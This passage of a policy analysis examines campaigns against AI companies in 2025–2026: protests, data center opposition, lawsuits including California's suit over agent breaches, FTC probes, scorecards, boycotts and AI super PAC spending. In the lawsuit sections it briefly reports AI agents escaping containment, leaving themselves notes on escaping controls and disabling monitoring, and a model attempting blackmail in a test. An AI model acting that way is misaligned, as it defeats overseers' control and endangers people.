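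In August 2025, PauseAI UK published an open letter from more than 60 British politicians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. News coverage of the letter established that the company had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A few months later, the company gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK's organizers suggest the letter and the early access are connected. But the institute was also seeking access to new models through its own contacts, and the pressure came from politicians signing a letter, so this is weak evidence that marches work.

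The effect of the July 11 march in San Francisco is even harder to assess, because OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins that month and employees published "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. Any of the three could have made executives more willing to talk about slowing down, and a list of protests isn't enough to separate their effects.

### Opposition to data centers

The results of local campaigns against data centers, the buildings that house AI computers, are easier to measure because each project either goes ahead or doesn't. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, tracks US projects that it considers blocked or delayed amid opposition.

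| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|
| First report, to March 2025 | – | $64 billion |
| April to June 2025 | – | $98 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The last row comes from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), which adds that the 45 projects made up more than half of the large projects Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of opposition groups more than doubled in early 2026, from 396 to 833. By the next report, it had risen only to 843.

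Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* counts a project as blocked if local authorities deny it a permit or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition. It counts a project as delayed if opposition, a lawsuit or a longer review disrupts the schedule while the developer keeps seeking approval. Of the $64 billion, $18 billion was blocked and $46 billion was delayed. A single disputed development in Prince William County, Virginia, accounted for more than half of the delayed amount.

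Developers later revived some blocked projects. Tract, for example, withdrew a $14 billion project in Arizona in May 2024, then announced a similar one nearby that August. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a different site as a separate project, so it still counts the withdrawn one as blocked. Without that project, the blocked total would fall from about $18 billion to $4 billion. The delayed list includes a $3 billion project in Powhatan County, Virginia, that officials had already approved.

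Data Center Watch acknowledges that opposition is rarely the only cause of a delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) includes a forecast that up to half of the world's data centers due to open in 2026 could be late, and also cites limited power supplies and shortages of grid equipment as causes.

Opponents of data centers are winning more often even by a stricter count. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae counted 16 US data center projects canceled after community opposition between July and September 2026, compared with seven a year earlier. Local governments denied seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The canceled projects represented an estimated $64 billion in planned investment.

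Campaigns against data centers have an advantage over protests outside OpenAI because a data center needs permission from local officials, who answer to a small number of voters. No local board has to approve the training of a new AI model. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters removed two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled it the next month. Some places now act before anyone proposes a specific project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes one example, a moratorium in Independence County, Arkansas, that lasts through 2031.

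Blocking a data center may do little for AI safety. Most opponents object to electricity bills, water use, noise or lost property value, and a developer can satisfy them by building elsewhere. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that construction in the main US markets reached a record in the first half of 2026, even as local approval became a bigger obstacle. If enough places refused, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, which could slow every company. But companies could build abroad, and a shortage wouldn't make them test their models more carefully.

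### Violence against Sam Altman

OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after a threat it linked to someone formerly associated with Stop AI. In April 2026, Sam Altman's home in the city was attacked more than once. In the best-documented attack, prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old Texas man of throwing a Molotov cocktail over the fence. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he is also accused of threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside. Prosecutors say he had written about opposing AI companies and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. In July, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19.

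Protest groups condemned the violence, and PauseAI UK says its commitment to nonviolence is absolute. Moderates in the Austrian experiment benefited from distancing themselves from radicals, but a lone attacker differs from an organized group. If the attacker was psychotic, his actions are poor evidence of where the movement's arguments lead, but opponents can still use the attack to portray everyone who warns about extinction as dangerous.

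Public worry about AI stayed high after the attack, according to the YouGov and Navigator Research polls. But the poll questions weren't about protesters, so people could have become more worried about AI while thinking less of the groups campaigning against it. Measuring the damage would take surveys about named groups before and after the attack, like those on Friends of the Earth around the M25 blockade. Even these surveys could miss the effect on AI companies' staff. An engineer who has seen a colleague's name on an attacker's list may be less willing to meet any campaigner, including one from a group that has only marched.

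## Lawsuits, public criticism and pressure campaigns against AI companies

An AI company has to answer a lawsuit, unlike a march outside its office. Strategic litigation means suing mainly to change how an organization behaves, rather than to get compensation. Critics have also pressured AI companies outside court by grading their safety practices, publicizing broken promises and urging customers to leave.

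### How a lawsuit can work without a win

In US courts, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath before trial. People outside the case can then use whatever becomes public. Florida's June 2026 complaint against OpenAI quotes a 2017 note reading "maybe we should just flip to a for-profit", according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The note had become public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought and lost.

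Delay can also be expensive for a company that expects to win. Half of SoftBank's $40 billion investment in OpenAI depended on the company removing its cap on investors' profits by early 2026. A court order delaying the change past that date would have put $20 billion at risk. If OpenAI's lawyers had seen even a 10% chance of losing that money, the expected loss would have been $2 billion, a good reason to offer concessions.

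Insurers can add pressure by charging more for risky conduct or requiring safeguards, but they can also refuse to cover AI. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. A company that has to cover its own losses has more reason to be careful, but no insurer checks its safeguards.

Most civil cases end in a settlement, which can include changes that a judge might not have ordered. When Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books, it also agreed to destroy the files. But settlements are often secret. Families who blamed the chatbot company Character.AI for their children's deaths and injuries settled with it and Google in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so the public will probably never see much of the evidence.

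### Why catastrophic risk is hard to take to court

Someone who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe usually can't sue over that risk. A plaintiff in a US federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. A future injury has to be imminent, not just possible. Even after an injury, the plaintiff has to prove causation. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm and could have done it with other tools.

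Damages also work badly for the largest risks, because nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone, and a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $852 billion, OpenAI's valuation in May 2026, has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but its expected liability is at most $852 million a year.

Courts can sometimes order defendants to prevent harm before it happens. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions, although most of the harm from climate change was still to come. In a similar case, a lower court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45%, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2024 because it could not determine what percentage the law required of one company. A judge asked to order "safe" AI development would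 have the same difficulty, since experts don't agree on which tests are enough to show that a system is safe.

State attorneys general avoid some of these obstacles. State laws let them sue on the public's behalf over deceptive business practices or a "public nuisance", which is an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety. They can sue without having been injured themselves, and they can ask a judge to stop the conduct.

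### Musk's lawsuit and the campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued, accusing Sam Altman and others of betraying its mission by turning it into a business. He wanted damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman removed from the board. He also wanted OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company reversed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

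On May 18, 2026, a jury took two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder), so they didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal, which will be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one (Fortune, 2026).

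The case is relevant to catastrophic risk because nonprofit control was supposed to let OpenAI's board put safety ahead of profit. But the judge didn't want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Most of the trial's revelations were about executives' honesty. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 describing Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", though he later signed a letter supporting Altman's return (Fortune, 2026). Altman kept his job, and OpenAI's new structure remained in place.

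A public campaign over the same restructuring achieved more. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which its nonprofit would give up control of the business. Former employees, legal scholars and a coalition of California nonprofits urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, to block it. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. Altman attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, which is unusually direct evidence of its cause. That October, the attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring on conditions, including that the nonprofit's safety committee keep the power to stop a release.

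The campaigners only had to persuade two officials who already had legal power over OpenAI, so they did not need standing to sue. Their win was partial because the new structure removed the limits on investors' profits, and a committee's power to stop a release matters only if its members are willing to use it.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Demands for documents can also work against a company's critics. In 2025, as part of the Musk case, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy group, said a sheriff's deputy served him at home during dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages about a California AI safety bill, as well as information about Encode's funding. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI company watchdog called the Midas Project, said OpenAI asked his group to list every journalist, congressional office and former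 employee it had talked to about the restructuring.

OpenAI replied that several groups had opposed its restructuring while Musk was suing over it, and that it wanted to know who funded them. That was fair to ask of Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's request to block the restructuring. But Musk didn't fund Encode or the Midas Project, and messages about a state bill had little to do with his claims. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

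Such a subpoena costs a large company very little, but a nonprofit with a handful of staff may have to spend weeks on it and hire a lawyer. Johnston said the dispute also made it hard for his group to get insurance. The greatest harm may be that sources are discouraged, since an employee thinking of talking to a watchdog now has to consider that the company could demand the watchdog's messages.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

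The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself. Many similar suits followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law had helped file a dozen suits against OpenAI before adding four more in October 2026. Many of the suits are now coordinated in a single proceeding in California.

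Companies changed their products long before any trial. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. The lawsuits probably sped up these changes, but the companies faced other pressure too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, and bereaved parents testified to Congress that month.

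These cases concern consumer harm, and parental controls do nothing to stop a model escaping human control, but the cases could set precedents that matter for catastrophic risk. If courts decide that a chatbot is a product and that its developer has a duty to test it for foreseeable dangers, a later plaintiff could argue that the same duty covers a model that helps someone make a weapon. Companies may also draw the narrower conclusion that they should protect children and collect less evidence about other dangers.

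### The state attorneys general

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, the first such suit by a state. It wants a court to declare the marketing of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance and to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the product as safe, according to the privacy group EPIC. Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that a coalition of attorneys general was investigating it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). On October 14, eight more states filed separate suits, using the same outside lawyers and long identical passages.

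Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that suing OpenAI separately let each state use its own consumer fraud law. Her Kansas counterpart, Kris Kobach, said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where members had submitted more than 150 bills, most of which had not had a committee vote (Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Meta's recent settlement may also have encouraged the states. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that Meta agreed in August to pay $16.7 billion to settle claims about social media addiction. The post also counts about 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI and argues that they could bankrupt the company.

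The eight October suits are mainly about children, suicide and bad medical advice. Bernard and Hendrix note that they also mention agents committing computer crimes, and that Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The complaints also draw on warnings from whistleblowers, so employees who spoke out years earlier are now influencing lawsuits brought by others.

Of the lawsuits against AI companies, California's bears most directly on loss of control. In August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face break-in, including notes that an agent left itself about escaping its controls (Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz (2026), in *California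 Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

Bonta is also seeking $2,500 for each violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The total depends almost entirely on how a court would count violations. If each of 80 escapes counted once, OpenAI would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for the company. If each of 10 million Californians who saw a misleading safety claim counted, it would owe $25 billion. A California court took something like the second approach with Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh. It counted each misleading communication as a separate violation, and the company had to pay about $302 million.

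The suits had changed little at OpenAI by early December. When the states' investigation became public in June, the company said the latest ChatGPT had more safeguards for vulnerable users, but it had been adding them since 2025. It published reports and strengthened its controls after the Hugging Face incident, months before California sued. A court order could have a larger effect, though it would bind only OpenAI.

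### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards as well as privacy, so the probe goes beyond the agency's earlier inquiry into chatbots and children. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned that the probe could be expensive and could force it to change how it designs its models. No such change has been made public yet, and the FTC can close a probe without taking action.

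The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A deceptive practice misleads consumers about something that matters to them. An unfair one causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. Because likely injury counts, the agency has some room to act before a disaster. Deception is usually easier to prove, but the FTC can't accuse a company of breaking a safety promise it never made. Enforcement based on deception could therefore lead companies to promise less, unless a law such as California's requires them to publish safety policies.

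### Scorecards, watchdogs and open letters

Public criticism doesn't depend on a court, so critics can use it against a company that has broken no law. The Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known scorecard, the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade companies on areas such as risk assessment and information sharing. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

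A scorecard lets a journalist or a job applicant compare companies quickly, and lets a safety team tell its managers that a rival is ahead. But it mostly measures what companies publish, so a company could raise its grade by writing a better policy without following it. It is also hard to show that grades change decisions, since the companies that improve might have improved anyway.

Watchdog groups check whether AI companies keep their promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if they couldn't keep a model's risks below that threshold. Four more signed later. The Midas Project tracked whether they met the February 2025 deadline, and METR counted 12 companies with published policies soon afterwards. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding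 model without safeguards that its own policy required, which could violate California's safety law. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the policy's wording was ambiguous.

A similar dispute over wording prompted the August 2025 letter from British politicians about Google DeepMind. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March but did not publish its first safety document for the model until about three weeks later. It said it had met its commitments and described the first release as experimental. The letter asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it. A specific request like this works better for a campaign than a general accusation of carelessness, because the company can easily agree to it and anyone can check whether it has.

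### Shareholders and customers

Shareholders can propose that a company report on its AI risks. In 2024, 37.5% of votes at Apple's annual meeting supported a proposal for a report on its use of AI. It failed, but managers tend to notice a vote of that size. Shareholder proposals work less well at frontier AI companies. Alphabet's founders hold about half of its votes, and Anthropic's co-founders have a narrow majority on most matters, so they can defeat any proposal they dislike. Under the rules in force in 2025, an investor also had to hold at least $25,000 of a company's shares for a year before filing a proposal. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares at its November 2026 listing would have to wait until late 2027.

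The QuitGPT boycott, which asks people to cancel ChatGPT, began in early 2026 over a political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and US immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's technology. It grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon that Anthropic had refused. An app-data company found that US users removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on the day after the deal as on the day before. Altman soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added limits on domestic surveillance.

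The boycott may have contributed to that change, but OpenAI's own employees were objecting at the same time. The campaign claimed more than 1.5 million supporters. Even if all of them had used ChatGPT and quit, they would have made up less than 0.2% of its weekly users. Many supporters switched to Claude, which briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. A boycott like this can reward one company for refusing a contract, but it doesn't slow the race because it moves money from one frontier developer to another.

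### What cage-free campaigns suggest

Campaigns for cage-free eggs are the best-measured example of this kind of pressure. A group such as The Humane League first asks a company privately to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. If the company refuses, the group uses advertisements, emails to executives and protests at the company's restaurants or shops until the company agrees. The group then tells the company's competitors that it will target them next.

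By 2023 companies had made roughly 2,400 cage-free pledges worldwide. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that The Humane League founded, counted 89% of those due by 2022 as fulfilled. The alliance has an interest in a high figure and relies heavily on what companies report, but the cage-free share of American hens did rise, from under 10% in 2015 to about 40% in 2024. State laws against cages caused part of that rise. Some of the largest pledges have failed, and Walmart and Kroger fell behind on theirs.

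In the bargaining model's terms, these campaigns work because the cost of agreeing, *c*, is low and agreeing reliably ends the pressure. A restaurant chain pays slightly more for eggs and passes some of the increase on to customers. Frontier AI companies would find it far more expensive to stop training larger models, and would fear losing to rivals that didn't stop. There are also only a few of these companies, so a campaign can't start with easy targets and build momentum over hundreds of wins. Much of their income comes from businesses, which are harder to mobilize than diners.

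Pledges about AI are also harder to check than cage-free pledges. An inspector can see whether a barn has cages, whereas an AI company usually judges its own safeguards. About 60% of the signers of the Seoul commitments had published a policy by early 2025, but publishing a policy is closer to making a pledge than to carrying it out.

The method could still work for demands that are easier to meet, such as publishing test results on the day of release or giving outside auditors a fixed amount of time with each model. Smaller developers may be better first targets than OpenAI, because they could lose a large share of their customers in a scandal.

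### The dispute over criticizing companies publicly

Safety advocates disagree about whether public criticism punishes the wrong companies. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test, and the report drew alarming headlines. A company that hadn't run the test would have had nothing to report. California's complaint against OpenAI raises the same problem, since it cites the company's own disclosures that internal agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

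Suppose that disclosing a flaw does a company 4 units of harm through bad publicity, while hiding it does 20 if someone finds out. With a 15% chance of exposure, the expected harm from hiding the flaw is 3 units, so the company hides it. If whistleblower protection and outside audits raise that chance to 30%, the expected harm rises to 6 and the company discloses. Critics can therefore discuss bad news openly, and they can reduce the penalty for disclosure by directing their anger at companies that publish nothing, or that disclose a problem and then fail to fix it.

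Another objection to public criticism is that critics lose access to the companies, though the Midas Project never had any. Its weakness is that it has to argue from published documents, so a company can reply that the group has misread them. Advocates with access can clear up such misreadings privately, but if all advocates value access too much, none will say publicly that a company has broken a promise.

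The main argument for public criticism is that it makes safety-washing riskier. The eight states accuse OpenAI of keeping up a façade of safety through its nonprofit status and an unfulfilled pledge to give more computing power to safety research. Companies sometimes break promises they meant to keep, so the pledge alone doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. There would be stronger evidence of deception if a company kept using a promise in its publicity after managers had decided not to fulfil it, or rewrote a rule just before the rule would have stopped a release.

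Safety-washing can be subtler than a broken promise. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues gave many language models both general ability tests and tests advertised as measuring safety. Scores on many of the safety tests correlated strongly with general ability. A company could therefore report better "safety" scores by building a more capable model, without any extra work on safety. Ordinary readers can't detect this from a press release, so critics with technical skills are important, including those who would never join a boycott.

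## Election spending and partisan backlash

Lawsuits under existing law have limits, and the people who write new laws have to win elections. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 campaign. Some of that money came from opponents of strict regulation and some from people who want more regulation. Many safety advocates fear that such contests will make AI a partisan issue, as climate change became in the United States. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the movement must avoid this "at all costs".

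### What election money can buy

A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise unlimited sums from people, companies and unions to support or oppose candidates. It can't give money to a candidate or plan its spending with one. It has to certify this independence under penalty of perjury when it reports a large purchase on the Federal Election Commission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures*. Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can stay anonymous by giving to a nonprofit that passes the money on. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies and leading figures gave to super PACs and such "dark money" groups before the election.

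The most obvious use of the money is to win seats, but that is hard to do with advertising. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman estimated from 49 field experiments that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. Most of those experiments tested mail, phone calls and canvassing. A later study by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found that television advertising wins some votes, and more in races for lower offices than for president. Spending is likely to have the most effect in primaries, where the candidates share a party and voters know less about them.

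Election spending can also deter legislators who are never targeted. If a legislator sees millions of dollars spent against a colleague who sponsored an AI bill, they may decide not to sponsor one. This can work even if the advertisements changed no votes, as long as legislators think they did.

A third benefit is access. In another experiment, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group revealed that the attendees were donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to take part. The experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

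### The two networks

Leading the Future wants a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which draws on FEC filings, reports that the group copied the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, Fairshake, and shares a strategist with it. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the group $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna gave $25 million together.

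Public First formed in response and supports stronger safeguards. The nonprofit behind it, Public First Action, told Axios in June that it had raised $80 million. Anthropic gave the nonprofit at least $20 million, on condition that nobody use the money to influence federal elections.

| Network | Arm | Main focus | Spending on races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big | Democrats | $18.8 million |
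| Leading the Future | American Mission | Republicans | $16.3 million |
| Leading the Future | Building the Future | One pro-data-center Republican | $2.5 million |
| Public First | Jobs and Democracy | Democrats | $18.5 million |
| Public First | Defending Our Values | Republicans | $7.9 million |

The totals are about $37.6 million for Leading the Future and $26.4 million for Public First. Smaller groups spent the rest.

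Anthropic's condition makes Public First's finances harder to follow. By the end of September, Public First Action had given about $24 million to the network's super PACs, according to the donor lists in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First*. If the nonprofit kept to the condition, all of that came from other donors, whose names it doesn't have to publish. Anthropic's gift may still have helped indirectly, by paying for staff and issue campaigns so that other donors' money could go to elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticized this secrecy early in the campaign. Donors who gave openly include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and several Anthropic researchers. Leading the Future also has a dark money affiliate, Build American AI.

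### Alex Bores in New York

State legislator Alex Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. Think Big spent $8.16 million against him, according to Transformer's *Think Big*, and Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million for him. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that other groups that favor AI safety rules brought the total on his side to about $19 million.

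An early attack advertisement warned that laws like the RAISE Act would produce a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WYSU (2026). Other advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities. Democratic primary voters had more reason to object to that job than Leading the Future's donors did.

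Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Leading the Future had defeated a prominent critic without getting a friendlier representative, because Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

It isn't clear that the attacks defeated Bores. His supporters in the AI fight outspent his opponents by more than two to one. Lasher had once worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and had his endorsement. Outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race, so at least $13 million came from groups other than the AI networks and their allies. The attacks may even have helped Bores by making him famous. In The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, a spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy said that a crowded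 primary had become a two-way race between the act's author and a cosponsor.

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future warns them that it will target anyone who pushes for AI regulation without consulting the industry, and Public First promises to defend them. By that standard, the result of the race matters less than whether state legislators sponsored fewer AI bills afterwards. A fair test would compare legislators who followed the race closely with those who didn't, but most people who write AI bills will have followed it.

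### South Carolina and the November results

Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive race in November was on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. It spent $5.2 million supporting her in the primary runoff and general election, nearly half of it through a group that Transformer tracks as *Building the Future*. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

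The industry's support may have become a liability. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats to victory. But Democrats also won control of Congress and took Senate seats in states where AI groups spent far less, including Iowa and Kansas, so Graham might have lost even without the industry's support. The table lists six of the competitive House and Senate races that the networks entered.

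| Race | Spending by AI groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for the Republican in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her | Democrat |
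| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $310,000 for the Democrat. Public First: $857,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for the Republican in his primary | Democrat |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $599,000 against the Republican | Democrat |

The Democrat won every time, regardless of which network backed them. In Florida, the industry network backed the winner, and the network that wants stronger rules backed the loser. Party explains these results much better than AI money does, although the money could have had a small effect that these results don't reveal.

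Win rates are even less informative, because a super PAC can raise its rate by supporting candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Sherrod Brown's Senate races in Ohio suggest that even huge sums can do little against a national swing. Fairshake spent about $40 million against Brown in 2024 and took credit when he lost his seat. He won in 2026 even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out.

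### How often the advertisements mentioned AI

Many of the advertisements weren't about AI. Fairshake had set the pattern in 2024, when it rarely mentioned cryptocurrency and attacked candidates on whatever subject seemed likely to hurt them. Some AI groups did discuss the technology. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that in Kansas, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI while warning that left-wing Democrats would regulate it "for their benefit". FEC filings don't show what share of the advertisements discussed AI, because they record who paid, how much, and for or against whom, but not what the advertisements said.

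This limits what the election can show about public opinion, because a voter who turned against Bores over Palantir wasn't voting against AI regulation. It also limits the effect on polarization, because voters can't learn which party to side with on AI from an advertisement that never mentions it.

### Why the industry held back

Most of the networks' money went to primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that they had spent $50.7 million there and that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. That money can still worry legislators who face election in 2028, but the threat is weaker after so many defeats.

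OpenAI's employees also cost the network a large donation. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million but told staff around the end of September that he no longer intended to. He called the matter "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to show the pressure from staff. The $25 million was about two-thirds of what Leading the Future spent on races, and nearly as much as Public First spent on all of its races. A few employees' messages may therefore have weakened the industry's campaign more than any advertisement did. However, the network already had more money than it was using, so the gift might have changed little. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

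### What Democrats and Republicans think

Polls from 2021 to 2025 don't show Republican and Democratic voters moving apart on AI the way they did on climate change.

| Year and pollster | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI | 31% | 45% |
| 2023, Pew | Worried that government won't go far enough in regulating chatbots (people who had heard of ChatGPT) | 75% | 59% |
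| 2025, Gallup | Keep rules for AI safety even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| 2025, Pew | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| 2025, Pew | Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% |

Only the first and fourth rows use the same question. The gap between the parties on it shrank from 14 points to 1 as Democrats became more worried. Democrats are somewhat more likely to favor regulation, but large majorities of both parties do. The last row has the widest gap, probably because a Republican was president. Party conflict could therefore begin over who should control AI while voters in both parties still agree that AI should be controlled.

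These polls predate the 2026 campaign. In focus groups Engagious ran in the summer of 2026, conservatives and liberals still supported the same policies, but focus groups can't measure how common a view is. Agreement among voters also offers limited protection against partisan backlash, since Republican politicians turned against climate policy well before most of their voters did.

### The fights over state laws

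Politicians have split within parties as well as between them. The best evidence comes from attempts to override state AI laws with a federal law, known as pre-emption. In May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

The Senate was less united than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the provision's main Republican sponsor there, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee collapsed. Enough Republicans objected to the provision that it was sure to lose, and those who liked it then had no reason to defend an unpopular position. Blackburn wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, whose voices AI can imitate. Others thought Congress should not stop states from governing themselves, and few of the objectors mentioned human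 extinction.

Congressional leaders tried again in late 2025 to pre-empt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, but failed. President Trump then signed an executive order that December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, insisted that states could still regulate AI. Republican attorneys general in Florida, Iowa and Kansas later sued OpenAI. By early December 2026, Congress still hadn't passed the law that Leading the Future wanted.

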